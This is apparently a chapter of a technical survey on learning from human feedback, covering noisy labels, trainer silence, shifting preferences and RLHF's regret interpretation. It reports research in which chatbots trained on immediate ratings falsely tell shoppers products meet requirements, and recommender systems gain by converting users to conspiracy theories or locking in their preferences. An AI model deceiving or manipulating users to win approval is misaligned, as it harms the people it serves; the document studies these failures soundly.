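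An average of +1 looks the same after one approval as after ten. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), instead use the labels to work out the probability that an action is right. They assume that the trainer knows the right action and that each label agrees with this knowledge with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Opposite labels cancel, so only the difference matters, and starting from even odds the probability that the action is right is

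C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one net approval gives 0.8, two give 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94, and one net disapproval gives 0.2. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the result is always 0.5.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has one best action in mind for each state, so approving one action counts against the others. With two actions and C = 0.8, each extra label changes the odds by a factor of 4. After one wrong punishment, the good action in the earlier example has odds of 1 to 4. The learner chooses actions with these probabilities, so it still tries the good action on about one visit in five.

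This works only if the trainer answers "was that the right action?" A trainer who thinks the mediocre action is fairly good and marks it "right" three times lowers the odds of the good action to 1 in 256. Turning +0.2 into "right" discards the size of the value, which the learner needs.

Their algorithm, Advise, has another protection, because it also learns from a programmed reward. It multiplies the probabilities from the trainer's labels by those from its own experience, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and the labels give the good one a probability of 0.2 but experience gives it 0.9. The products are 0.18 for the good action and 0.08 for the other, so the good action gets a final probability of about 0.69.

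Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the trainer. They compared it with two methods by Knox and Stone that let evaluations influence the choice of action, and with adding evaluations to the reward. In the scores below, 0 is no better than learning without a trainer, and 1 is the best possible.

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect labels | Frogger, perfect labels | Pac-Man, noisy labels | Frogger, noisy labels |
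|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Evaluations added to each action's score | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Evaluations sometimes decide the action | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Evaluations added to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

"Perfect" means a correct label after every action, and "noisy" means a label after half of the actions, with 80% of those labels correct. Advise did best in three of the four cases, but it had advantages in this comparison. The simulated trainer made errors exactly as the formula assumes, and Advise was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept the settings that had suited perfect labels. Even with these advantages, Advise came third in Pac-Man with noisy labels.

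Nobody knows a real trainer's C, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates of it. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless, because two net approvals gave a probability of only 0.6. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that an overestimate can lead to a poor policy, especially if feedback is rare. At C = 1, a single net disapproval rules an action out, which brings back the trap from the previous example unless the learner's own reward or random play prevents it.

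*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the results promising but notes that no people took part. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended the idea to neural networks. In their method, whether an action is right is hidden, and the network must infer it from noisy labels. On average, the method matched or beat those they compared it with, but their trainers were also simulated.

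### What a trainer's silence means

Griffith and colleagues' learner ignores a trainer's silence, as TAMER does. A designer could instead record silence as 0, but then the meaning of 0 depends on an arbitrary scale. *Learning Something from Nothing* gives the example of a learner that receives 0. It could keep its behaviour, because 0 is better than −1, or change it, because it might have earned +1.

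In Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues' *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), the meaning of a trainer's silence depends on the trainer's habits. Of 227 people who trained a learner, 125 usually praised correct actions and stayed silent after wrong ones, so their silence was weak evidence that an action was wrong. Another 93 usually responded to both, six mostly just punished, and three rarely responded at all.

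Their algorithm, SABL, represents these habits with two numbers. The trainer withholds praise for an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and withholds punishment for one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The trainer also misjudges whether an action is correct with probability ε. The probability of silence is therefore

after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

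For a trainer who mostly praises, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. One silence therefore lowers the odds that the action was correct by a factor of about six. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the values of μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, these probabilities also swap, and silence becomes evidence that the action was correct. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

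When a trainer mostly praises, silence alone can even lead the learner to abandon a mediocre action. Suppose the trainer wrongly punishes the good action once, which makes the odds 19 to 1 against it. The learner switches to the mediocre action and gets no feedback the first two times. Those two silences multiply the odds in favour of the good action by about 38, which brings them to about 2 to 1 in its favour, so the learner goes back to it.

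Loftin and colleagues tested the approach with a virtual dog that had to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 points, and the dog ran in one of four directions. Participants trained the dog with two keys and stopped when they thought it had learned the task or never would. In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned every correct response in 53% of sessions. A TAMER-like learner that averaged evaluations and ignored silence did so in 17%, and one that counted silence as 0 did so in 19%.

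This version of SABL assumed equal values of μ₊ and μ₋ and so also ignored silence. Its advantage must therefore come from differences in how it handled explicit feedback. For example, it counted only the last press for each rat, so people could correct a mistake, while the other two learners added up all the presses.

The second study does isolate the effect of the trainer's silence. In it, 26 people with experience of training dogs finished at least one session with either SABL or I-SABL, a version that infers the trainer's habits during training. I-SABL infers when the trainer tends to stay silent from situations where explicit feedback has already made the right action fairly clear. It learned every correct response in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

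A wrong assumption about what a trainer's silence means slows learning. Loftin and colleagues simulated trainers on a 15-by-15 grid and measured the average number of steps the learner took to identify the intended task from 192 possibilities.

| Simulated trainer | Learner knows the habit | Learner infers the habit | Learner ignores silence | Learner assumes the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
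| Mostly praises | 65 | 69 | 153 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 51 | 76 | 191 | Usually failed |

Inferring what a trainer's silence meant worked nearly as well as knowing it, at least for trainers who mostly praised. Assuming the opposite meaning was far worse than ignoring silence, because the learner took the silence after every mistake as approval.

The simulated trainers' habits stayed the same, but real trainers' habits may not. *Learning Something from Nothing* cites earlier work in which people gave more neutral feedback as training went on. If a trainer who mostly gives praise leaves the room, a learner that has correctly inferred this habit will interpret every later silence as disapproval and unlearn what it was taught. Knox and Stone ignored silence for this reason, which still applies unless the learner can tell whether anyone is watching.

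### When the trainer misjudges the consequences

All these methods depend on errors that vary from one press to the next. More labels don't help when the error is consistent, and counting them as evidence can make the learner more confident in the wrong action. Suppose that only 30% of labels are correct in one confusing situation, but the learner uses C = 0.8 everywhere. After ten labels, the right action will typically have three approvals and seven disapprovals, so Δ = −4, and the formula gives that action a 1 in 257 probability of being right.

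A trainer needs new information to correct such an error. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides it by asking for the evaluation after the consequences are visible. The paper studies a chatbot that advises shoppers, who can't see a product's features and have to ask. A shopper who rates the conversation immediately is relying on a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's answers shape that forecast. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has the required 8K resolution, the shopper leaves happy and only later learns that it doesn't.

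Liang and colleagues call their method hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a simulated shopper decides what to buy, a language model works out what happens next, and the judge sees this outcome before choosing the better of two conversations. They trained otherwise similar chatbots on either immediate or hindsight judgements. For each kind of advice, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training, with a larger language model playing the shopper and the judge.

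They also scored how well the shopper really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. As training on immediate judgements went on, satisfaction rose while this score fell below 0. When training used judgements made with hindsight, both rose.

Two hundred people then tried the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each scenario. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and again afterwards. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

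| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopper's true score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart before they saw the outcome. Collecting more of these early ratings would therefore not have shown which chatbot served them better. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, the early ratings did not correlate significantly with the true score (p = 0.47).

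The study is strong evidence that the timing of a judgement can matter more than the number of judgements. It's weaker evidence about how people would train such a system, since a language model supplied all the training feedback. The outcome was also unusually easy to check, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The harm from bad financial advice may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

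Hindsight also changes what a trainer must be able to do for the label argument to hold. Knox and Stone ask for foresight and a quick response. Waiting for the real outcome removes the need for foresight but delays the response. Simulating the outcome avoids the delay, but then a model has to predict the outcome instead of the trainer. Liang and colleagues argue that this model's errors do less harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot can't improve its evaluations by distorting the shopper's expectations. The errors can still be systematic. If the model always predicts that cheap televisions last ten years, the judge's labels will contain that mistake however many simulations the judge watches.

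### How far an error spreads

The three readings also differ in what happens to an error once it has entered the learner. Suppose the trainer overrates the last step of the corridor by 1. In a short-sighted learner with a separate prediction for each cell and step, only that prediction changes. (A model that generalises will carry some of the error to similar situations.)

A reward maximiser passes the error back to earlier states. At γ = 0.9, the error adds 1 to the value of cell 3, 0.9 to cell 2 and 0.81 to cell 1, so it can change a decision made well before the trainer's mistake. Suppose a side passage leads from cell 1 to a dead end, its first two steps earn 0, and the trainer accidentally gives +4 for the third. The passage is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, more than the 2.71 for walking to the goal, so the far-sighted learner turns off at cell 1. The short-sighted learner compares +1 for continuing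 towards the goal with 0 for entering the passage, so it continues and never reaches the mistake.

Noisy feedback can also create loops. When Griffith and colleagues added labels to the reward, rare or inconsistent labels could make the learner circle endlessly. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until a ghost came near. In Frogger, they had to cut the reward for each label to 1 to prevent loops.

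However, a local error can have large effects. One wrong prediction in the middle of a corridor can keep a short-sighted learner from ever reaching the end, and foresight can help. Suppose the trainer wrongly gives −1 to an action that leads to the start of the three-cell corridor, while a mediocre alternative earns +0.2 and ends the run. A learner with γ = 0.9 that knows where the actions lead values the punished action at −1 + 0.9 × 2.71 ≈ 1.44 and takes it, while the short-sighted learner takes the alternative.

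COACH treats evaluations as comments on current behaviour, and a mistaken one changes the probability of an action rather than a stored prediction. If two actions are equally likely and the step size is 1, a mistaken −1 lowers the chosen action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.27. The learner still tries that action on about one in four visits to the state, and one correct +1 then raises its probability to about 0.61. The error affects only that state unless COACH's record of recent actions applies some of it to earlier actions.

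Looking ahead also amplifies consistent misjudgements more than random slips. If each step of a long route has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the route's total is 0.1 ÷ √(1 − γ²), or about 0.23 at γ = 0.9 and 0.71 at γ = 0.99. If the trainer instead overrates every step by 0.1, nothing cancels and the total is 0.1 ÷ (1 − γ) too high, which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. A learner that searches for the highest total will also tend to find the routes that the trainer overrates. Overrating an action by 0.1 changes a short-sighted learner's choice only where the best alternative is less than 0.1 better.

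## When the trainer's goals change

More labels cancel out a trainer's random errors only if the trainer's judgement stays the same while the learner collects them. In 2009 Knox and Stone called the trainer's evaluation function "a moving target" because they expected trainers to demand better behaviour for the same praise as a learner improved, though they had not tested this.

### How the target moves

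A trainer can raise standards while still wanting the same thing. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall. The owner first rewards the dog for going near the wall, then saves the larger rewards for touching it, and later for touching it higher up. Later experiments did find that praise fades as a learner improves. A model that learns only how the trainer ranks the actions is unaffected if the trainer lowers all their ratings by the same amount.

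A trainer's goal can also change. Suppose the corridor trainer decides that the learner should leave by a new exit at the other end. The old labels were accurate when the trainer gave them, but a learner that follows them now takes the wrong step in every cell. Fitting only the order doesn't help, because the order has reversed. Even with Ji and Chen's short windows, comparisons from before the change contradict those from after it.

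The learner's own behaviour can also change what the trainer wants. A music service that keeps playing jazz may turn a listener into a jazz fan, who then approves of songs they would once have skipped. The learner's earlier choices therefore help to produce its later labels, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where predicting a label doesn't change it.

Some changes are harder to classify. Knox, Fasel and Stone observed that trainers usually accept a range of behaviours as good enough. This range may widen if the trainer gets bored or narrow if the learner does better than expected, even though the trainer's goal stays the same.

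In all these cases, the evaluation depends on the trainer's current state of mind, m, as well as the state, s, and the action, a. TAMER fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to data from H(s, a, m), so Ĥ can become wrong when m changes.

Treating evaluations as reward doesn't solve this. A standard reinforcement learning task has a fixed reward function, and as Knox and colleagues point out, changing that function makes it a different task. A far-sighted learner also plans to reach states for evaluations that the trainer may no longer give when it gets there. Including m in the state description would make the reward function fixed again, if the learner could observe m. But a reward maximiser could then also gain by changing the trainer's state of mind.

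### Tracking a change and averaging out noise

Suppose the prediction for an action has settled at +1 and the trainer starts giving −1. With a step size of α, the prediction after n labels is

2(1 − α)ⁿ − 1

At α = 0.2, the prediction becomes negative after 4 labels. At α = 0.05, it takes 14.

The slower learner has an advantage when the goal is fixed and the labels only vary at random. The newest label enters the prediction with weight α, the one before it with weight α(1 − α), and so on. The variance of the prediction, as a fraction of the variance of a single label, therefore settles at

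α² × [1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …] = α ÷ (2 − α)

This is 0.11 for α = 0.2 and 0.026 for α = 0.05, and more labels don't reduce it. If the trainer presses the wrong key 20% of the time, a good action's labels average 0.6. Starting from a prediction of 0.6, it takes three wrong presses in a row to make the prediction negative with α = 0.2, and ten with α = 0.05.

The best step size depends on how quickly the trainer changes. Suppose the trainer's average evaluation drifts at random, with a standard deviation of d per label, and individual labels scatter around it with a standard deviation of s. For small step sizes, the mean squared error is roughly

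αs² ÷ 2 + d² ÷ (2α)

The first term is noise and the second is lag. Their total is smallest when α is about d ÷ s. For the trainer with the 20% error rate, s is 0.8, so the best step size is about 0.05 for a drift of 0.04 per label and about 0.2 for a drift of 0.16. But a designer rarely knows d in advance. Trainers may also keep the same goal for a long time and then switch suddenly, and then no single step size is right both before and after the switch.

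### What the trainer has to teach again

A short-sighted learner responds to a new label in the place where the trainer gives it. Suppose a trainer who used to give +1 for every step along the corridor now gives −1 for the step from cell 1, and standing still earns 0. The short-sighted learner stops taking that step as soon as its prediction for it drops below 0. A learner with γ = 0.9 that has fully learned the new evaluation still values the step at −1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 0.71, because it expects +1 for each of the steps from cells 2 and 3. It will keep walking until the trainer changes those evaluations too.

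The drawback appears when the trainer's goal changes. Suppose the trainer now wants the learner to use the new exit. The predictions for steps towards the old exit are all +1, and those for steps the other way are 0 because the learner has never tried them. With a step size of 0.2 and a separate prediction for each cell, the trainer has to press "bad" four times in every cell to reverse the learner. That is 12 presses for three cells and 120 for a corridor of 30.

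A far-sighted learner with a map can do better if the trainer has only ever rewarded it for reaching the exit. Four presses of −1 at the old exit and one of +1 at the new one are enough for a corridor of any length, because planning carries the new value back to every cell. But the learner has to find the new exit before the trainer can reward it, which could take a lot of wandering. Planning also spreads outdated evaluations, so the old exit attracts the learner from every cell until the trainer cancels the reward there. And if the trainer praised each step of the old route, the far-sighted learner must also unlearn all of that praise.

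### Old labels in preference data

Language model developers have this problem too, because they train on preferences gathered over long periods. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses where someone preferred one to the other. DPO gives every pair equal weight, so if people's preferences have changed, the older pairs look like labelling errors.

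Their version, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step at which someone expressed the preference and T is the present. Here γ discounts old labels instead of future rewards. Suppose preferences reverse after 80 of 100 time steps, with equal amounts of data in each. Outdated pairs make up 80% of the data, but at γ = 0.95 they carry only about 35% of the weight, so the recent pairs outweigh them.

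Son and colleagues simulated the changes. In one experiment, an automatic judge labelled the pairs up to a certain time step and a different judge labelled the rest. When the judges disagreed on more than 70% of pairs and the switch came late, NS-DPO predicted the current judge's preferences more accurately than standard DPO, by as much as 20%. The two methods did about equally well when the judges disagreed on fewer pairs or never switched. In another experiment, opinions on global issues shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored the change.

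They also tried two alternatives to weighting. Discarding all data outside a recent window eventually worked about as well as weighting in a small artificial problem, but took more training steps even when the window matched the change exactly. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the language model could learn how preferences had changed, made no meaningful difference. One likely reason is that the test used a later time step than any in the training data, so the model had to extrapolate.

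Weighting still requires the designer to estimate how fast preferences change. For their theoretical guarantee, Son and colleagues set γ using an upper limit on the total change, which they assume is known. The exact value mattered little in their artificial problem, where final accuracy was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9. The guarantee is also weaker than those of standard methods for fixed preferences, since halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

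A designer should keep old labels with their dates and decide how much weight to give them at each new round of training, because the trainer may return to an earlier goal and deletion is irreversible. Age is a crude guide to whether a label is out of date. Someone who has changed their mind about the length of answers probably still wants them to be accurate, yet a weight based only on age discounts both preferences equally. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes an objective that fits current preferences and adds a penalty for departing from behaviour people approved earlier. The penalty protects old lessons that still apply, but it also makes the model slower to adapt when the trainer has really reversed a preference.

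Two other approaches from 2026 learn during use. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews and learns which aspects of a product each user cares about. When a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, both versions of the system lagged behind. The version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better. The other was more prone to lock-in, which can also happen to a greedy TAMER learner after a wrong press.

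In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) update a language model after each reply from the user. They compare the probability of each word or word fragment in the model's response with the probability the same model would give it after seeing the user's reply. If a user asks for "yes" or "no" and complains about getting a sentence, the extra words become less likely. Because this signal depends on the model's current behaviour, it resembles an advantage more than a fixed label, and the method needs no store of old labels. But their tests of personal preferences used simulated users, so the tests don't show how well the method would follow real users' changes of mind.

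### Telling a change of goal from noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much real people's judgements vary over time. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in sessions spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

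On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random slips alone would produce the same disagreement whether the sessions were a day or a week apart, so this suggests that some people's judgements changed.

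These changes made people harder to predict. One kind of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their fitted models than for the 147 who were stable in both. The unstable group's models also tended to get worse as the models aged, and this trend was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

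Choices alone didn't show why people had changed. Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. They might have been tired, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight when changes are real, and using methods designed for noisy labels when they are random. They recommend also asking people for their reasons to find out which applies.

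*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that infer a person's reward function from a few examples instead of being retrained whenever preferences change. It finds that if the examples show only which of two options the person preferred, the model can't adapt to reward functions it hasn't seen before, even with unlimited data.

A run of contradictory labels is still evidence that the goal has changed. If a trainer slips 20% of the time, a label that contradicts the old goal is four times as likely after a change of goal as before one. If a designer initially puts the chance of a change at 1%, four contradictory labels in a row raise it to 72%, and five raise it to 91%. This calculation assumes that slips are independent, but a trainer who has mixed up the two keys will also produce a long run of contradictory labels.

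To check whether the trainer has really moved the exit, the designer can look at labels in other states. If the exit has moved, labels should reverse in every cell of the corridor, including for actions the trainer used to punish. A misjudgement about one cell should affect only that cell. Confusing the keys would also reverse every label, so the designer would have to rule that out by asking the trainer or testing them on an action whose merit isn't in doubt. Asking the same question again after a rest would help to rule out tiredness.

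Even a deliberate request may reflect only a temporary change. Someone who asks for a short answer because they are in a hurry may want long ones again tomorrow. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) argues that a chatbot has to decide whether each new observation should change its record of the user, leave the record unchanged, or be stored separately. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that immediate feedback misses how the user's opinion develops later, as it did with Liang and colleagues' shoppers.

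### Which version of the trainer should count

Even when a designer knows for certain that someone's wishes have changed, more accurate labels won't settle which wishes an AI assistant should follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice wants to be healthier and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

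Carroll and colleagues represent such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which includes the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both the world and the person. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer must choose whose judgement counts.

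In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob would rate being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing them three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations over three steps will convert him. If the steps continue forever and the discount factor is γ, converting him scores higher than doing nothing whenever γ is above 0.5. A system that maximizes only the immediate evaluation would do nothing, because Bob's first rating is −100.

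Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different answer to whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | The system can ignore all earlier objections |
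| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | The system may prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them improve on that development, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
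| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Less capable, and some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | A version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Freezing the person's initial preferences is meant to remove the incentive to change them, but it can also give the system an incentive to stop the person from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the system later may not help, because by then Bob would confirm that he likes conspiracy theories. Initial preferences can even lead the system to change someone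 in a way that makes them unhappy. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

Short-sightedness isn't a complete solution either. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but makes users trust the system less, so a short-sighted recommender will choose it even though a more far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing how far ahead a system looks can remove some incentives for influence but may create others.

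They class TAMER under real-time reward because the trainer evaluates each action as it happens. This correctly identifies whose judgement counts, but a TAMER learner with γ = 0 doesn't add up later evaluations, so the myopic objective describes it better. If the trainer's evaluations are full judgements, the trainer can also use their current wishes to punish an action that would change those wishes, if they notice that it would.

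Deciding how to weight old labels also means choosing which version of the trainer to favour. Giving recent labels much more weight favours the present trainer, while training a model once and then freezing it favours a past one. Son and colleagues acknowledge that their method does both, since it concentrates on preferences at the time of training and later users get a model that reflects past preferences. Giving all labels equal weight isn't neutral, because the resulting mixture may not match the trainer's preferences at any point in time. Carroll and colleagues expect such mixtures to be poor compromises unless they are carefully designed.

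A designer would need to know how the trainer's wishes would have developed without the learner to find out whether the learner changed them. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from this natural development. A designer could estimate that influence by randomly assigning some people to use the system and others to go without, then asking both groups the same questions over several weeks. A lasting difference between the groups would show influence, but not whether it was acceptable, since some systems, such as tutoring systems and therapy chatbots, are meant to change their users.

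## The same choice in training language models

Companies that train chatbots on people's judgements face the same choice Knox and Stone faced with trainers who gave feedback by pressing one of two keys. The companies can treat a judgement as a complete evaluation of one reply, or as one reward to be added to others over a longer conversation.

### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training chatbots, has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model that gives each reply a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

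P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. Fitting these scores is ordinary supervised learning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard classification problem.

In the second stage, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Developers usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

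A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm treats each token as an action that receives no reward until the reply is complete. But the user responds only to the whole reply, so Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, treat the reply as the action and the token-by-token procedure as a way of selecting it. On this view, the developers of ChatGPT and of Sparrow, another chatbot, scored each reply separately and gave it no credit for anything that happened later in the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

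RLHF therefore resembles TAMER, with two main differences. RLHF usually starts from comparisons instead of scores, and a language model has to learn a policy for producing good replies because there are far too many possible replies to check them all.

### Partial return and regret

Knox and colleagues found that what the reward model learns depends on what people look at when they compare two pieces of behaviour.

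Suppose that every step in the corridor gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the goal, and that later rewards are not discounted. The best possible return is −3 from cell 1, −2 from cell 2 and −1 from cell 3. A person watches two clips that start in cell 2, one in which the learner steps towards the goal and one in which it steps away.

Most RLHF research assumes that people compare partial returns, meaning the sum of the rewards inside each clip. Both clips contain one step that costs 1, so people should be equally likely to prefer either. The alternative is that people compare regret, which is how much of the best possible return the learner gave up during the clip:

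regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

The step towards the goal has a regret of −2 − (−1 − 1) = 0, and the step away has a regret of −2 − (−1 − 3) = 2. If the probability of a preference depends on the difference in regret, people will prefer the step towards the goal with probability σ(2), or about 88%. This prediction seems much closer to what people would do, and Knox and colleagues report that the regret model also explained real people's preferences better in their earlier work.

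Under both assumptions, training fits a function g(s, a) whose sums over clips best predict people's choices. If people compare partial returns, g approximates the reward. If they compare regret, each action contributes Q* − V* to the comparison, so g approximates the optimal advantage A*. In the corridor, A* is 0 for every step towards the goal, −2 for a step away from it in cells 2 and 3, and −1 for bumping into the wall in cell 1.

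A developer who assumes partial returns will treat g as a reward and sum it over time, even if g already accounts for each action's consequences. The regret model in effect applies the label reading to comparisons. Unlike the advantages COACH relies on, A* doesn't depend on the learner's current policy, so the right label for an action stays the same as the learner improves.

### When looking ahead changes nothing

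Adding up optimal advantages is harmless if they are exact. Knox and colleagues prove that if the best action in every state scores exactly 0, the policies that maximise the return are those that always take a highest-scoring action.

The proof is short. No score is above 0, so no return can be above 0. A learner that always takes an action scoring 0 gets a return of exactly 0, so V* is 0 in every state. The value of any action is then

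Q*(s, a) = g(s, a) + γ × 0 = g(s, a)

The discount factor no longer appears, so short-sighted and far-sighted learners will choose the same actions. In the corridor, a learner that paces between cells 2 and 3 loses 2 on every round trip, so the positive circuits that trapped Knox and Stone's far-sighted learners can't arise.

The learner still gains nothing from looking ahead here, because the immediate scores already contain everything it needs. But the scores are a helpful reward for a learner that does look ahead. Q-learning needed less experience to learn from the fitted advantages than from the task's true reward.

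A fitted function won't be exact, though, and as with Ji and Chen's comparisons, nothing fixes its zero point. Suppose the fitted function is 1.2 too high everywhere in the corridor. Steps towards the goal now score 1.2, and steps away from it in cells 2 and 3 score −0.8. A short-sighted learner still walks to the goal, but a learner with γ = 1 gains 0.4 on each round trip between cells 2 and 3, so it never finishes.

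Knox and colleagues predicted that the most rewarding loop would determine which approach did better. If that loop's total reward is positive, a far-sighted learner avoids ending the task, and if it is negative, the learner tries to end the task. They compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. The approaches performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them.

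A developer can move the zero point in two ways. One is to subtract each state's highest score from all the scores in that state, which removed every difference between the two approaches in the 90 grid worlds. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change which policy is best if people were really comparing partial returns. They prefer to let clips run past the end of the task, adding steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. This moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

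The same analysis gives a new interpretation of chatbot training. If the reward model predicts true rewards, setting γ to 0 in a conversation is hard to justify, since rewards are meant to accumulate. The developer can't use the comparisons to choose γ either, because each clip contains only one reply and the fitted model is the same at any γ. If the reward model predicts optimal advantages instead, γ makes no difference, so the developer can justify running the same code. Knox and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the method works so well despite its doubtful assumptions.

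The regret explanation is attractive, but it was tested only on simulated preferences in grid worlds. To report regret accurately, people comparing replies would also have to foresee how the conversation would go after each one. If someone prefers a confident full answer when a clarifying question would have led to a better result, they rank the two replies in the wrong order, and short-sighted training on that ranking teaches the model to give the worse reply.

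### Where supervised and reinforcement learning coincide

A developer can also choose between supervised and reinforcement learning in the second stage, when training the language model itself. In one case, both methods make the same update to the model.

Suppose a model writes several answers to a prompt, and people mark each answer 1 if they approve of it and 0 if they don't. A policy-gradient step changes the model's adjustable numbers θ by

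Δθ = α × average of [R(y) × ∇log π(y)]

where y is an answer the model has just written, R(y) is its mark, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. (COACH uses the same rule, since ∇log π is the same as ∇π ÷ π.) Answers marked 0 contribute nothing. The terms that remain are those for the approved answers, and they add up to the step that supervised learning would take to imitate those answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use this equivalence in their experiments.

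If people approve 4 answers out of 10, supervised learning and the policy gradient add the same four terms. Supervised learning usually divides the total by 4 instead of 10, which makes the step longer but doesn't change its direction. With several prompts, the directions match only if the developer keeps every approved answer. If the developer keeps only one per prompt, a prompt the model gets right 10% of the time counts as much as one it gets right 90% of the time. The policy gradient gives the harder prompt a ninth of the easier one's weight.

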